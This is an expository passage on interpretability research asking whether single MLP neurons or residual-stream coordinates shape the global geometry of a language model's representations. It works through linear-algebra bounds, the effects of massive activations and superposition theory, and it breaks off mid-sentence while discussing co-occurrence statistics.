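# Do single neurons shape the geometry of a language model's representations, or only activate within it?

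## Neurons, coordinates and the geometry of representations

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. It represents each token as a list of numbers, and a list of 768 numbers is also a point in a space of 768 dimensions. Tokens that the model treats alike tend to lie near each other, and properties such as gender often correspond to directions in the space. Researchers call this pattern the geometry of the model's representations. The network also contains neurons, units that each compute one number per token. Neurons help produce the points, so they must have some effect on the geometry, but the size of that effect is unsettled. A single neuron might alter the whole pattern, or it might only activate within a pattern set by the training data, the architecture and many thousands of other neurons.

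### One layer of a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers, networks that consist of a stack of similar layers. Before the first layer comes a lookup: the model stores one vector (a list of numbers) for every token in its vocabulary. The smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, vectors of 768 numbers and 12 layers. The stored vector is the starting value of the token's residual stream, a running total to which every layer adds its output. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the residual stream as a communication channel, since it does no processing of its own and the layers affect one another only through it. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write the update in layer i as

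r⁽ⁱ⁾ = r⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ + a⁽ⁱ⁾ + m⁽ⁱ⁾

where r is the residual stream of one token, a the output of the layer's attention and m the output of its MLP.

Attention moves information between tokens. For each token, an attention head compares a vector computed from that token with vectors computed from the token itself and all earlier ones. It converts the resulting scores into weights that add up to one, then adds the weighted mixture of those tokens' contents to the current token's residual stream. Each layer has many heads working in parallel. Heads often put much of their weight on one token that carries little meaning, usually the first in the text. Researchers call this token an attention sink.

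The MLP (multilayer perceptron, also called the feed-forward layer) handles each token separately. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, write its output as a sum with one term per neuron:

m = f(x·k₁) v₁ + f(x·k₂) v₂ + … + f(x·kₙ) vₙ

Here x is the token's vector as the MLP receives it. Neuron i takes the dot product of x with its input vector kᵢ and applies a nonlinear function f, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. The result is a single number, the neuron's activation, which scales the neuron's output vector vᵢ. After training, vᵢ is the same for every token, so an active neuron moves every token's vector along the same line, by an amount that depends on its activation for that token. The smallest GPT-2 has 3,072 neurons per layer, four for each dimension of the residual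 stream, and 36,864 in all. Some output vectors have a clear theme. One of Geva and colleagues' examples raises the probability of "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda".

Newer models such as Meta's Llama family use a gated MLP, in which each neuron has two input vectors. The neuron takes the dot product of its input with each vector, passes one result through the activation function f, multiplies that by the other result, and scales its output vector by the product (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026, *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*). Researchers do not agree on which of these numbers to call the activation. According to *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025), most studies use the output of f alone. That paper uses the full product, because a neuron with a large value of f still adds almost nothing to the residual stream when the other factor is small.

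One more operation matters for the geometry. Attention and the MLP do not receive the residual stream as it stands; the model first rescales each token's vector, a step called normalization. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, give the formula for the version in the Llama models, RMSNorm:

RMSNorm(x) = √d · x / ‖x‖

where d is the number of dimensions and ‖x‖ the length of the vector, so that every vector comes out with length √d. (LayerNorm, the older version in GPT-2, also subtracts the average of the coordinates.) Normalization ties the coordinates to one another. In two dimensions, RMSNorm turns the vector (3, 4) into (0.85, 1.13). If a neuron adds 9 to the first coordinate, the vector becomes (12, 4) and its normalized form is (1.34, 0.45). The neuron added nothing to the second coordinate, yet the next layer receives that coordinate at well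 under half its former size.

### Two things called "neuron"

Papers use "neuron" for both MLP units and coordinates of the residual stream. The survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025) defines a neuron as an intermediate dimension of the feed-forward layer, which is the MLP unit described above. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) refers to "individual neurons" with extreme values in the residual stream, and *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) counts each of the d numbers in a residual-stream vector as a neuron.

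Those d numbers are coordinates. Contributions from all the neurons and attention heads add up in each coordinate, which computes nothing itself. In GPT-2 a typical MLP neuron adds something to all 768 coordinates, and each coordinate receives contributions from all 3,072 neurons in every layer. Keeping "neuron" for the MLP unit and "coordinate" for one of the d numbers is clearest, even when a paper uses different terms.

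Arora and colleagues searched Llama 3.1 8B for small sets of units that could reproduce the model's choice between singular and plural verbs with all other units held at their average values. The sets were about 100 times smaller when the units were MLP activations than when they were coordinates of the MLP's output vector. Earlier researchers had mostly tested the output coordinates, called them neurons, and concluded that neurons are a poor unit of analysis.

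### The cloud, its shape and its orientation

The residual-stream vectors that a model produces at one layer for many tokens form a point cloud. A matrix X can store this cloud, with one row per token and one column per coordinate. The cloud's shape consists of the distances and angles among its points. Its orientation is the direction in which it extends furthest and how its structure lines up with the coordinate axes. Global geometry means the shape and orientation of the whole cloud, rather than the positions of a few points.

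Rotating a set of points changes its orientation but not its shape. For example, a rotation of the plane about the origin by roughly 53 degrees sends any point (x, y) to (0.6x − 0.8y, 0.8x + 0.6y). It moves A = (5, 0) to (3, 4), B = (0, 5) to (−4, 3) and C = (10, 5) to (2, 11). Both coordinates of all three points change, but A is still √50 from both B and C, and B and C are still 10 apart. However, A and B no longer lie on the axes, so each now has two nonzero coordinates instead of one.

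Two numbers that recur in this literature summarize how evenly a cloud fills its space. Both start from the singular values of X, σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σᵣ, which measure the cloud's extent along successive perpendicular directions, beginning with the strongest. Their squares add up to the total squared length of all the rows, so each direction j has a share

pⱼ = σⱼ² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + … + σᵣ²)

Anisotropy is the largest share, p₁. It runs from 1/r, when all directions count equally, to 1, when every point lies on one line through the origin. Matrix-based entropy takes all the shares into account:

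H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + pᵣ log pᵣ)

A low value means that a few directions dominate. Queipo and colleagues use both formulas in this form. Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, start from a family of entropies with an adjustable order α,

S = log(p₁^α + p₂^α + … + pᵣ^α) / (1 − α)

which approaches H as α approaches 1, the case they mostly use. For the points A, B and C the squared singular values are 150 and 25, so the anisotropy is 6/7, or 0.86, and the entropy is 0.59 bits out of a possible 1. The rotated points give exactly the same values, because a rotation changes where the strongest direction points and leaves alone the share of length that lies along it. Both numbers therefore describe shape and carry no information about the axes.

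One distant point can dominate these formulas because they use squared distance from the origin. This weakness matters for any claim about single neurons. For example, moving C to (100, 50) while leaving A and B in place raises the anisotropy to 0.998. A value near 1 can therefore mean either that the cloud has flattened onto a line or that one token lies far from an otherwise unchanged group.

### Features and axes

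Many properties of a text correspond to directions in representation space. In word vectors, for example, subtracting the vector for "man" from that for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a vector close to "queen". A direction along which the model encodes such a property is called a feature direction, and the further a point lies along it, the more strongly the property is present. A feature direction need not coincide with any neuron or coordinate axis.

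Some neurons respond to a single recognizable property. Many respond to several unrelated ones, and researchers call these polysemantic. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) explain polysemantic neurons by superposition, in which a network encodes more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are not at right angles. In one of their small trained networks, five features that rarely occurred together shared a plane as the corners of a pentagon. Five directions cannot all lie on two axes, so at least some axes must serve several features. A polysemantic unit may still carry information. As de Varda and colleagues point out, it can have a preference among the things it responds to that a random mixture of all units would lack.

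A model's native basis is the set of coordinate axes it actually has, as opposed to a rotated set. Whether these axes are special depends on the operations that act on them. Elhage, Hume and colleagues argue that word vectors have no special axes, because one could transform all the vectors by a random invertible matrix, apply the inverse to the weights that follow, and get an identical model with entirely different coordinates. By the same reasoning, the residual stream should have no special axes either. The reasoning fails inside the MLP, because f acts on each activation separately. For example, if f turns negative numbers into zero, applying f to B = (0, 5) and then the rotation above gives (−4, 3), while rotating first and then applying f gives (0, 3).

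A basis is privileged if its axes carry more meaning than randomly rotated axes do, or recur more across models. De Varda and colleagues distinguish these properties because independently trained models could share axes that match no linguistic category. The MLP architecture gives a reason to expect a privileged basis in its activations, but does not guarantee that features line up with neurons. In theory, the residual stream's axes should be arbitrary. However, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, found that a 200-million-parameter transformer had outlying values in particular coordinates, which should not occur with arbitrary axes.

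### Four questions in place of one

Neuroscientists have debated a similar question for decades. De Varda and colleagues trace the single-neuron tradition to Hubel and Wiesel, who in 1968 described cells in the visual cortex that respond to lines of a specific orientation, and to later recordings of human cells that fire for one person or object. The opposing tradition looks at patterns across populations of neurons. In the frontal lobes of macaques, many cells respond to several aspects of a task at once, and what they respond to changes with context. The answer for brains seems to depend on the region and the task, which suggests there may be no single answer for language models either.

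The question also needs narrowing because any neuron with a nonzero activation moves some points, and so literally changes the geometry. The interesting claims are about changes to the cloud of points as a whole. These claims fall into four kinds, each of which can be tested separately.

| Can one neuron or coordinate … | Evidence that it shapes the geometry | Evidence that it only activates within it |
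|---|---|---|
| (a) set the cloud's dominant direction? | Silencing it removes or turns the strongest direction across many texts, and silencing comparable units does not | The direction survives the loss of any one unit, because many supply it |
| (b) rescale the cloud through normalization? | Changing it alters many tokens' normalized vectors in coordinates to which it adds little, and the effect vanishes when experimenters hold the scale factor fixed | The scale factor barely moves, and the effect runs along the unit's own output direction |
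| (c) give the axes a meaning that rotated axes lack? | Native axes match other models, or properties of language, better than randomly rotated axes | Rotated axes match just as well |
| (d) fix the geometry during training? | Altering it early in training leads to a different final geometry, by more than a new random seed does | Models whose individual neurons differ reach the same geometry, and changes to data, architecture or training method move it |

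Most tests of (a) and (b) rely on ablation, in which experimenters set a unit's activation to zero, or to its average over a dataset, and observe what changes. The choice between zero and the average can decide the result. A neuron that is always on at a nearly constant level adds nearly the same vector to every token, so replacing its activation with the average changes almost nothing. Setting it to zero shifts every representation by nearly the same vector, which leaves the distances between points nearly intact but can change the anisotropy a great deal, since anisotropy depends on where the origin is. Arora and colleagues also warn that the unit may seldom take the value zero in normal use, so that the rest of the network receives inputs unlike any it received in training.

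Deleting the whole output of an MLP can show that the layer is responsible for a dominant direction, but not that a single neuron is. Massive activations are the strongest candidates for cases where single neurons shape the geometry. These are values in a few coordinates at a few tokens that are hundreds to thousands of times the usual size, or more. Even these values may be sums of contributions from several neurons.

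Question (c) concerns only orientation. Comparing native and rotated axes can show whether researchers lose information when they study shape and ignore the axes, as standard methods for comparing models do. It cannot show that any coordinate influences the shape of the cloud, because a rotation preserves every distance.

Question (d) requires experiments on models during training. Silencing a neuron in a trained model shows whether the geometry depends on that neuron now. The neuron might have influenced how the other weights changed early in training and since become dispensable, or it might have begun to matter only after the rest of the geometry had formed. Ablating it after training cannot distinguish between these histories.

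## How much one neuron can change a cloud of points: the linear algebra

Linear algebra limits how far the removal of one neuron can change a cloud, and the limits follow from the size of the neuron's contribution alone. Let X be the matrix of the cloud just after one layer's MLP. Stack the neuron's activations, one per token, into a column g, and call its output vector v. The neuron's contribution to X is then

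E = g vᵀ

a matrix of the same dimensions as X, whose row for token t is the activation gₜ times v. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, use this form for the gated MLPs of newer models. All the rows of E lie on one line, so E has rank one, rank being the number of independent directions among a matrix's rows. Hence the name "rank-1 sub-update" for a single neuron's term in *RACE* (2026). An attention head has more freedom. In the smallest GPT-2 each head passes 64 numbers per token to the residual stream, so its term can have a rank of up to 64.

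Switching the neuron off turns X into X − E. The size of the change is ‖E‖ = ‖g‖ · ‖v‖, the length of the activation column times the length of the output vector. This product is also the only nonzero singular value of E.

Suppose 1,000 tokens each have a 768-dimensional vector of length 100. The total squared length is 1,000 × 100², or 10 million. If one neuron adds a vector of length 5 at 10 of these tokens and nothing at the others, its term has a squared length of 10 × 5² = 250, which is 0.0025% of the total, and a size of √250, or about 15.8.

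That percentage somewhat understates the possible effect of removing the neuron, because the neuron's vector may overlap with the rest of the token's vector. If a token's vector has length 100 and the neuron contributes 5 units in the same direction, removing the neuron reduces the length to 95 and the squared length from 10,000 to 9,025. If the neuron contributes 5 units in the opposite direction, removing it increases the length to 105 and the squared length to 11,025. Over ten tokens the change is at most 10,250, which is about forty times the neuron's own share but still only 0.1% of the total.

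### How far the singular values can move

Anisotropy and matrix-based entropy depend only on singular values, so a limit on the singular values limits both. The simplest one is Weyl's bound, which O'Rourke, Vu and Wang (2013), in *Random perturbation of low rank matrices*, give in this form, with σⱼ for the singular values of X and σ′ⱼ for those of X − E:

|σⱼ − σ′ⱼ| ≤ ‖E‖ for every j

By Weyl's bound, removing the neuron moves no singular value by more than the size of the neuron's term, which is 15.8 in the example cloud. If the cloud's strongest direction holds a fifth of the total squared length, its singular value is √2,000,000, or 1,414, and removing the neuron shifts it by at most 1.1%. Weyl's bound allows for any change of that size, but this neuron changes only ten rows of length 100, so the overlap argument gives a tighter limit. The squared length along any direction changes by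 at most 10,250, so the anisotropy of 0.2 moves by less than 0.0013.

The low rank of E imposes a separate restriction, one that holds however large the neuron's activations are. Barbarino and Noferini (2020), in *The limit empirical spectral distribution of Gaussian monic complex matrix polynomials*, state the rule for square matrices, and adding rows or columns of zeros extends it to any others. For a change of rank one it reads

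σⱼ₊₁ ≤ σ′ⱼ ≤ σⱼ₋₁

so each new singular value lies between the old neighbours of the one it replaces. Mathematicians call this interlacing. In a perfectly even cloud all 768 singular values of the example equal 114. Interlacing then fixes 766 of them at exactly 114 after the removal of any neuron, and only the largest and the smallest can move.

Interlacing also means that one neuron can change the number of singular values above any threshold by at most one. If a cloud has three directions with singular values far larger than the rest, no single neuron in that layer can be directly responsible for more than one of them. Likewise, one neuron cannot directly produce both of the directions that a ring of points needs. But a neuron with a large enough term could produce one dominant direction by itself.

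### How far the dominant direction can turn

A cloud's strongest direction can turn even if its strength barely changes. The limit on the turn comes from Davis and Kahan, who proved it for symmetric matrices, and from Wedin, who extended it to matrices such as X. In O'Rourke and colleagues' version, the angle θ between the old and the new strongest direction satisfies

sin θ ≤ ‖E‖ / (σ₁ − σ′₂) and therefore sin θ ≤ 2‖E‖ / (σ₁ − σ₂)

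The second form is weaker but uses only the intact cloud, so researchers can compute it before they ablate anything. Both forms divide the size of the neuron's term by a gap between singular values. The strongest direction therefore hardly turns when its singular value is far above the next one, but may turn a long way when the two are close.

If the strongest direction in the example has a singular value of 1,414 and the other 767 directions share the remaining squared length equally, each of those has a singular value of 102. The gap is 1,312, so the second form gives a turn of at most 1.4 degrees.

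Even that is pessimistic for most neurons, because it assumes the worst possible alignment. *Spectral Methods for Data Science* (2020) contains a version of Wedin's theorem whose numerator depends on how E lines up with the strongest direction. Two overlaps enter, and the larger one counts:

- the overlap between the neuron's output vector and the strongest direction in the space;
- the overlap between the tokens where the neuron is active and the tokens that extend furthest along that direction.

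Nearly all pairs of random directions in 768 dimensions have a cosine below 0.1. If this is true of the neuron's output vector and the strongest direction, and all 1,000 tokens extend equally far along the strongest direction, then both overlaps are at most 1.6 instead of 15.8, and the limit on the turn drops to about a tenth of a degree.

The limits are uninformative when the two strongest directions are nearly equal in strength. The second form gives no information once the gap is at most 2‖E‖, which is 31.6 in the example, because a sine never exceeds one. The top direction can turn a long way in that range. Suppose the two largest singular values are 125 and 118, and all the others are near 114. Suppose also that only the neuron's ten tokens extend along the strongest direction, by 39.5 units each, of which the neuron supplies 5. Without the neuron, these tokens extend 34.5 units, the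 singular value drops to 109, and the former runner-up becomes the strongest direction, so the top direction turns by 90 degrees. But the original top direction held only 0.16% of the squared length, and its successor holds 0.14%, so no direction meaningfully dominated the cloud. An experimenter who reports only the angle would mistake this for a large effect.

Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, prove similar limits for lower-ranked directions, which depend on the gaps on both sides. They also use a two-by-two example to show that their bound for symmetric matrices can come within a factor of two of the true rotation, so better mathematics could tighten it only a little.

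A group of neurons can make changes that one neuron cannot. Twenty neurons that share an output direction and are active on the same ten tokens add a vector of length 100 to each token. That is 20 times the length one neuron adds and 400 times the squared length, because squared length grows with the square of the number of neurons pushing in the same direction. If neurons push in unrelated directions, their squared lengths only add. All 3,072 neurons in a layer of the smallest GPT-2, each as strong as the one in the example, would then account for 7.7% of the total squared length.

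The measured effects of whole layers are similarly modest. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) reports that in Pythia-2.8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the MLP at the bottleneck layer, where compression is strongest, lowered the cloud's effective rank (roughly the number of directions that matter) by 6.6% on average. Attention at the same layer raised it by 5.4%. The confidence intervals are wide, from 1.7% to 12.9% for the MLP, but the signs agreed in all six combinations of model and dataset. These averages don't show whether thousands of neurons contribute equally or a few account for nearly all of the change.

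### One token that outweighs the rest

The size of a neuron's term depends on how many tokens it acts on and how strongly. The table compares three neurons in the example cloud.

| What the neuron adds | Size of its term | Share of the total squared length |
|---|---|---|
| A vector of length 5 at 10 tokens | 15.8 | 0.0025% |
| A vector of length 5 at all 1,000 tokens | 158 | 0.25% |
| A vector of length 10,000 at one token | 10,000 | about 91% |

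A neuron that is active on every token can produce the strongest direction in an otherwise even cloud. If the cloud is centred at the origin, adding the same vector of length 5 to every token raises one direction's share from 0.13% to 0.38%, three times the share of any other direction, but the anisotropy stays close to zero.

The third row is of another kind. Massive activations can give one token, usually the first, a vector this much longer than the rest, and Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues prove what one such token must do to the singular values. Let x₀ be the vector of the huge token, M = ‖x₀‖² its squared length, and R the sum of the squared lengths of all the other tokens. Two numbers then matter. The norm ratio is

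c = M / R

and the alignment term is

α = (‖x₁‖² cos² θ₁ + ‖x₂‖² cos² θ₂ + …) / R

where θᵢ is the angle between token i and the huge token. The norm ratio compares the huge token with everything else put together, so a long text lowers it. It rises if the huge token grows, and equally if the others shrink. The alignment term is the fraction of the others' squared length that lies on the huge token's line. It is 0 if they are all at right angles to that line and 1 if they all lie on it, in either direction, because squaring removes the sign of the cosine.

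Their Theorem 1 is the inequality

σ₁² ≥ M + αR

The proof uses the fact that the square of the largest singular value is the most squared length that the cloud has along any single direction. The cloud's squared length along the huge token's direction is therefore a lower bound for that square. The huge token contributes all of M to this squared length, and every other token contributes its own squared length times cos² θᵢ. The contributions from the other tokens add up to αR.

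Corollary 2 turns this into statements about the usual measures. The total squared length is M + R, and dividing both sides of the theorem by it gives the anisotropy:

p₁ ≥ p, where p = (c + α) / (c + 1)

At most (1 − α)R of squared length remains for all the other directions together, so the strongest direction exceeds their sum by a factor of at least

σ₁² / (σ₂² + … + σᵣ²) ≥ (c + α) / (1 − α)

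The entropy cannot exceed the value it would have if the strongest direction held exactly p and the other r − 1 directions divided the remainder equally:

H ≤ −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) + (1 − p) log(r − 1)

This last inequality requires p to be at least 1/r, which is no obstacle when one token is huge.

We can check the formula on the three points from the previous section, A = (5, 0), B = (0, 5) and C = (10, 5). If C is the long point, then M is 125, R is 50, c is 2.5 and α is 0.5. The formula gives 3/3.5 = 6/7, which is exactly the anisotropy of those points.

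If one of the 1,000 tokens instead has a length of 10,000 and the other 999 stay at 100, M is 100 million, R is 9.99 million and c is almost exactly 10. Even if every other token is at right angles to the huge one, so that α is zero, one direction holds 0.909 of the total squared length. The entropy is at most 1.3 bits, compared with 9.6 bits for an even cloud in 768 dimensions. If a fifth of the other tokens' squared length lies along the same line as the huge token, the anisotropy rises to at least 0.927. The alignment term matters little once c is large, and Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that the bound without it, p₁ ≥ c/(c + 1), was close to the measured values in the middle layers of real models.

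The formulas are derived for a single huge token, but real texts can contain several, and then the alignment term becomes important. If two tokens of length 10,000 are at right angles, the strongest direction has a guaranteed share of only 48%, because the second token counts as part of R. If they point the same way, the guaranteed share is 95%. Several huge tokens could therefore produce one dominant direction or a few strong ones, but never more dominant directions than there are huge tokens.

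The theorem does not depend on where the huge vector comes from. If one neuron supplies nearly all of it, that neuron's term has a size of about 10,000, and removing it removes the dominant direction. The cloud's strongest direction is then the strongest direction among the ordinary tokens. If ten neurons each supply 1,000 units along the same line, removing one leaves a token of length 9,000, and the guaranteed share falls only from 0.909 to 0.890. Both arrangements produce the same cloud before any neuron is removed, so distinguishing them requires ablating individual neurons or decomposing the token's vector into their contributions.

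Meanwhile, ordinary neurons lose most of the little influence they had on the strongest direction. Deleting a token's row is a rank-one change, so interlacing applies. If the largest singular value of the 999 ordinary tokens is 1,413, the second singular value of the cloud with the huge token is at most 1,413, and the first is at least 8,587 larger. The neuron with a term of size 15.8 can then turn the strongest direction by at most 0.2 degrees.

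### Leaving the huge token out of the measurement

The huge token has a large effect on the anisotropy only when it is included in the calculation, because its length has not moved the other 999 points at that layer. Deleting its row and recomputing the anisotropy gives the value for ordinary tokens, which is 0.2 if the strongest direction among them holds a fifth of their squared length.

This choice affected the results in a study of protein language models, which process sequences of amino acids instead of words. An earlier version of *Towards Understanding the Shape of Representations in Protein Language Models* (2025) included the token that marks the beginning of the sequence for one model, ESM2, and the token that marks the end for another, Ankh. These tokens tended to have much longer vectors than the others, and excluding them raised the estimates of effective dimension. The dimension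 still expanded and then contracted across layers, which suggests that in those models the boundary tokens had lowered the estimates but had not created this pattern.

Whether a huge token "shapes the global geometry" thus depends on which tokens the cloud includes. A neuron that creates a huge token sets the dominant direction of the cloud of all tokens but doesn't change the cloud of ordinary tokens at the same layer. The cloud of ordinary tokens seems more relevant to most questions about meaning, since the huge token is usually a marker without content. Even in the cloud of all tokens, normalization cuts the huge token's share of the total squared length to one in a thousand before the next layer receives the cloud.

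### What later layers add

All these limits concern the layer where the neuron adds its term. Every later layer takes the altered cloud as input and computes something different from it. If F stands for everything the next layer adds, then removing the neuron changes the cloud after that layer by

D = E + F(X) − F(X − E)

The first part of D is the neuron's own term, E, which persists in the residual stream. The remainder can have any rank, since attention carries the change to tokens where the neuron was inactive, and later neurons with other output vectors respond to it. Interlacing with a shift of one place is therefore no longer guaranteed after even one more layer. D may also be larger or smaller than E. Weyl's and Wedin's bounds still hold with ‖D‖ in place of ‖E‖, but researchers have to run the model twice to measure D, because the neuron's activations and output vector no longer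 determine its size.

For a huge token, this indirect effect can be the main one. Deleting the token from the prompt changes the other tokens' representations, whereas deleting only its row from X does not. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) reports that Gemma 7B's representations differed with and without the special first token, and that the difference grew with prompt length. The representations were also much more widely dispersed around their mean when the token was present. The paper's explanation is that heads attending to the first token add almost nothing to the residual stream, because the vector they retrieve from it is very short, so ordinary tokens mix less with one another. Without the first token, the heads must attend to other tokens, which makes those tokens more alike.

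That experiment removes a whole token, which is a coarser intervention than switching off one neuron. But a neuron that made the first token huge could affect the ordinary tokens in the same way, even though it adds nothing directly to any of them. The effect would reach them when they attend to the first token in later layers.

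## What superposition and feature-direction theories predict

The limits from linear algebra depend on the size and direction of a neuron's contribution, which linear algebra cannot predict. The theory of superposition predicts that single neurons have little influence on the geometry. If a network encodes its features as directions spread over many units, each unit carries a small part of many features, and the distances among representations depend on the angles between the feature directions.

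### More features than dimensions

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress a list of numbers and then restore it. Each of the n numbers in the list x stands for a feature of the input, such as a floppy ear in a photograph. The network has only m dimensions to store them in, fewer than n. It computes

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

where h is the stored vector, b is a list of learned constants and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Column i of W, written Wᵢ, is the direction of feature i. Training minimizes the squared error of the restored list, with each feature's error weighted by an importance that the researchers choose. Each feature is zero with probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1.

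The matrix WᵀW has one row and one column per feature, and each entry is the dot product of two feature directions. A diagonal entry near 1 means the network encodes that feature, and one near 0 means the network has dropped it. An off-diagonal entry measures interference, which is how much one feature's activity changes the reconstructed value of another.

A network with two features and one hidden dimension shows why sparsity matters. It can keep feature 1 and drop feature 2, or encode them in opposite directions, as +1 and −1. With opposite directions, if only feature 1 is active, with value 0.6, the hidden value h is 0.6. The network then restores feature 1 as 0.6 and feature 2 as ReLU(−0.6) = 0, and both are correct. Errors occur only when both features are active and partly cancel. At 90% sparsity, this happens in 1% of inputs, whereas dropping feature 2 causes an error in the 10% of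 inputs where it is active. If both features are always active, the opposite directions fail on every input.

A feature's importance also affects whether it gets its own dimension. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with five dimensions on 20 features of declining importance. When the features were dense, the five most important each got their own dimension and the network dropped the rest. As sparsity rose, the less important features began to share dimensions, and eventually all the features did. In a smaller experiment, networks switched abruptly between dropping a feature, having it share a dimension and giving it its own.

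Features that are equally important and equally sparse settle into regular shapes. In two dimensions, three of them form an equilateral triangle and five form the pentagon mentioned earlier. Changing how often one feature occurs rearranges the others. When Elhage and colleagues made one of the five more frequent, the other four moved away from it. When they made it about 2.5 times rarer, the other four formed two pairs of opposite directions and the rare feature ended up at zero.

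### Why no coordinate is special

Suppose two tokens, s and t, have feature lists xₛ and xₜ. Since h = Wx, the squared distance between their stored vectors is

‖hₛ − hₜ‖² = (xₛ − xₜ)ᵀ WᵀW (xₛ − xₜ)

This formula depends only on the feature values and the overlaps in WᵀW, not on the coordinates of h. If O is a rotation, replacing W with OW changes the coordinates but not the overlaps, because (OW)ᵀ(OW) = WᵀW. The rotated network therefore gives the same output for every input. This is why Elhage and colleagues had to rotate and flip their trained two-dimensional solutions to a common orientation before comparing them.

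The geometry follows from how all the features overlap, and a coordinate is just one of many possible axes along which to measure it.

### Zeroing one coordinate

Even if coordinates are arbitrary, removing one can do harm. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) uses an example with five features in three dimensions. Rock, paper and scissors lie 120 degrees apart in a plane, at (0.5, 0.87, 0), (0.5, −0.87, 0) and (−1, 0, 0). Heads and tails lie opposite each other on the third axis, at (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, −1). The table gives the distances between related features before and after setting one coordinate to zero.

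| Pair | Intact | First coordinate zeroed | Second coordinate zeroed | Third coordinate zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock and paper | 1.73 | 1.73 | 0 | 1.73 |
| Rock and scissors | 1.73 | 0.87 | 1.50 | 1.73 |
| Paper and scissors | 1.73 | 0.87 | 1.50 | 1.73 |
| Heads and tails | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Zeroing the first coordinate changes the three equal distances of 1.73 to 0.87, 0.87 and 1.73, which flattens the triangle into a line with scissors in the middle. Zeroing the second makes rock and paper identical. Rotating the triangle within its plane would change how much each distance shrinks, but removing any one axis of the plane would still halve the sum of the squared distances, from 9 to 4.5.

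Zeroing one coordinate has a large effect on global geometry in two dimensions but almost none in 4,096, the width of Llama 3.1 8B's residual stream. In a random vector of length 1, the squares of the 4,096 coordinates add up to 1, so a typical coordinate has a size of about 1/64. The inner product of two such vectors is a sum of 4,096 terms, each about 1/4,096 in size and with a random sign. Most of the terms cancel, so the inner product is typically about 1/64, or 0.016. Zeroing one coordinate removes one term and changes the inner product by about 0.0002, under 2% of its typical size. The distance between the vectors is about 1.414 and shrinks by less than 0.0002. Zeroing 100 random coordinates would change the inner product by only about 0.0024.

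For any cloud of points, removing one of d coordinates reduces the squared distance between two points by exactly 1/d of its value on average, because a squared distance is a sum of squared differences, one per coordinate. The average is 1/2 for the triangle and 1/4,096 here. But each coordinate is guaranteed to be close to that average only if the features are spread out.

Suppose instead that two feature directions of length 1 both have a value of 0.5 in the same coordinate and are otherwise random. Their inner product is then about 0.25, and zeroing that coordinate reduces it to about 0.01. If some features lie only along one coordinate, as with the third axis in the table, zeroing it removes the distinction between them and leaves everything else intact. The prediction that one coordinate hardly matters therefore assumes that feature directions are spread over many coordinates. Elhage,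 Lasenby and Olah found outlying coordinates in a trained transformer, which is a reason to doubt that this assumption holds everywhere in real models.

### The linear representation hypothesis

Carrying the toy result over to language models requires the assumption that their features are directions too, which researchers call the linear representation hypothesis. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, state it formally. A representation h satisfies the hypothesis, for a given list of properties, if there are directions w₁, w₂, … such that

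h(x) ≈ ρ₁(x) w₁ + ρ₂(x) w₂ + …

where ρⱼ(x) measures how strongly text x has property j. Among the evidence that the survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) reviews is a direction in activation space that separates true from false statements across many topics. Some properties need more than one direction. Models place the days of the week and the months on circles, which take up a plane.

*Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) calls the hypothesis informal and lists among its open questions why the structure should be linear and how far the linearity extends. According to *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026), there is no accepted theory of how language models organize meaning in their internal spaces.

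Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that the hypothesis's name covers several different claims: a feature may be a constant offset between pairs of points, a weighted sum from which one can recover a property, or one term in a sum like the one above. All three claims remain true under any invertible linear change of coordinates, if one transforms the features to match. Such changes include rotations, so none of the claims favours particular axes. They also include stretches that alter angles and lengths, so the hypothesis, even if true, does not by itself determine the cloud's shape.

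A language model computes the probability of each possible next token from the dot product of a context vector and a vector for that token. As with word vectors, a matching change to the context vectors can therefore compensate for any invertible linear change to the token vectors, as *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) notes. Earlier in the network, normalization allows fewer such changes because it depends on a vector's length, which a rotation preserves but a general stretch does not.

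Like anisotropy and entropy, most common measurements carry no information about the axes. Of the roughly twenty that Yao and colleagues list, the only one that depends on individual axes is a sparsity penalty that treats each coordinate separately.

Near-right angles between features are also weaker evidence than they seem. Yao and colleagues cite an argument by Golechha and colleagues that such angles are typical in high dimensions. The 4,096-dimensional example is consistent with this, since the inner product of 1/64 between untrained vectors corresponds to an angle of 89.1 degrees.

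### Deriving the geometry from text

If the overlaps between features determine the geometry, the next question is what determines the overlaps. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive them from how often words occur together. They start with word-embedding models, which learn one vector per word from these frequencies alone. Let Pᵢ be the frequency of word i and Pᵢⱼ the frequency with which words i and j appear near each other. Such models approximately reproduce the score

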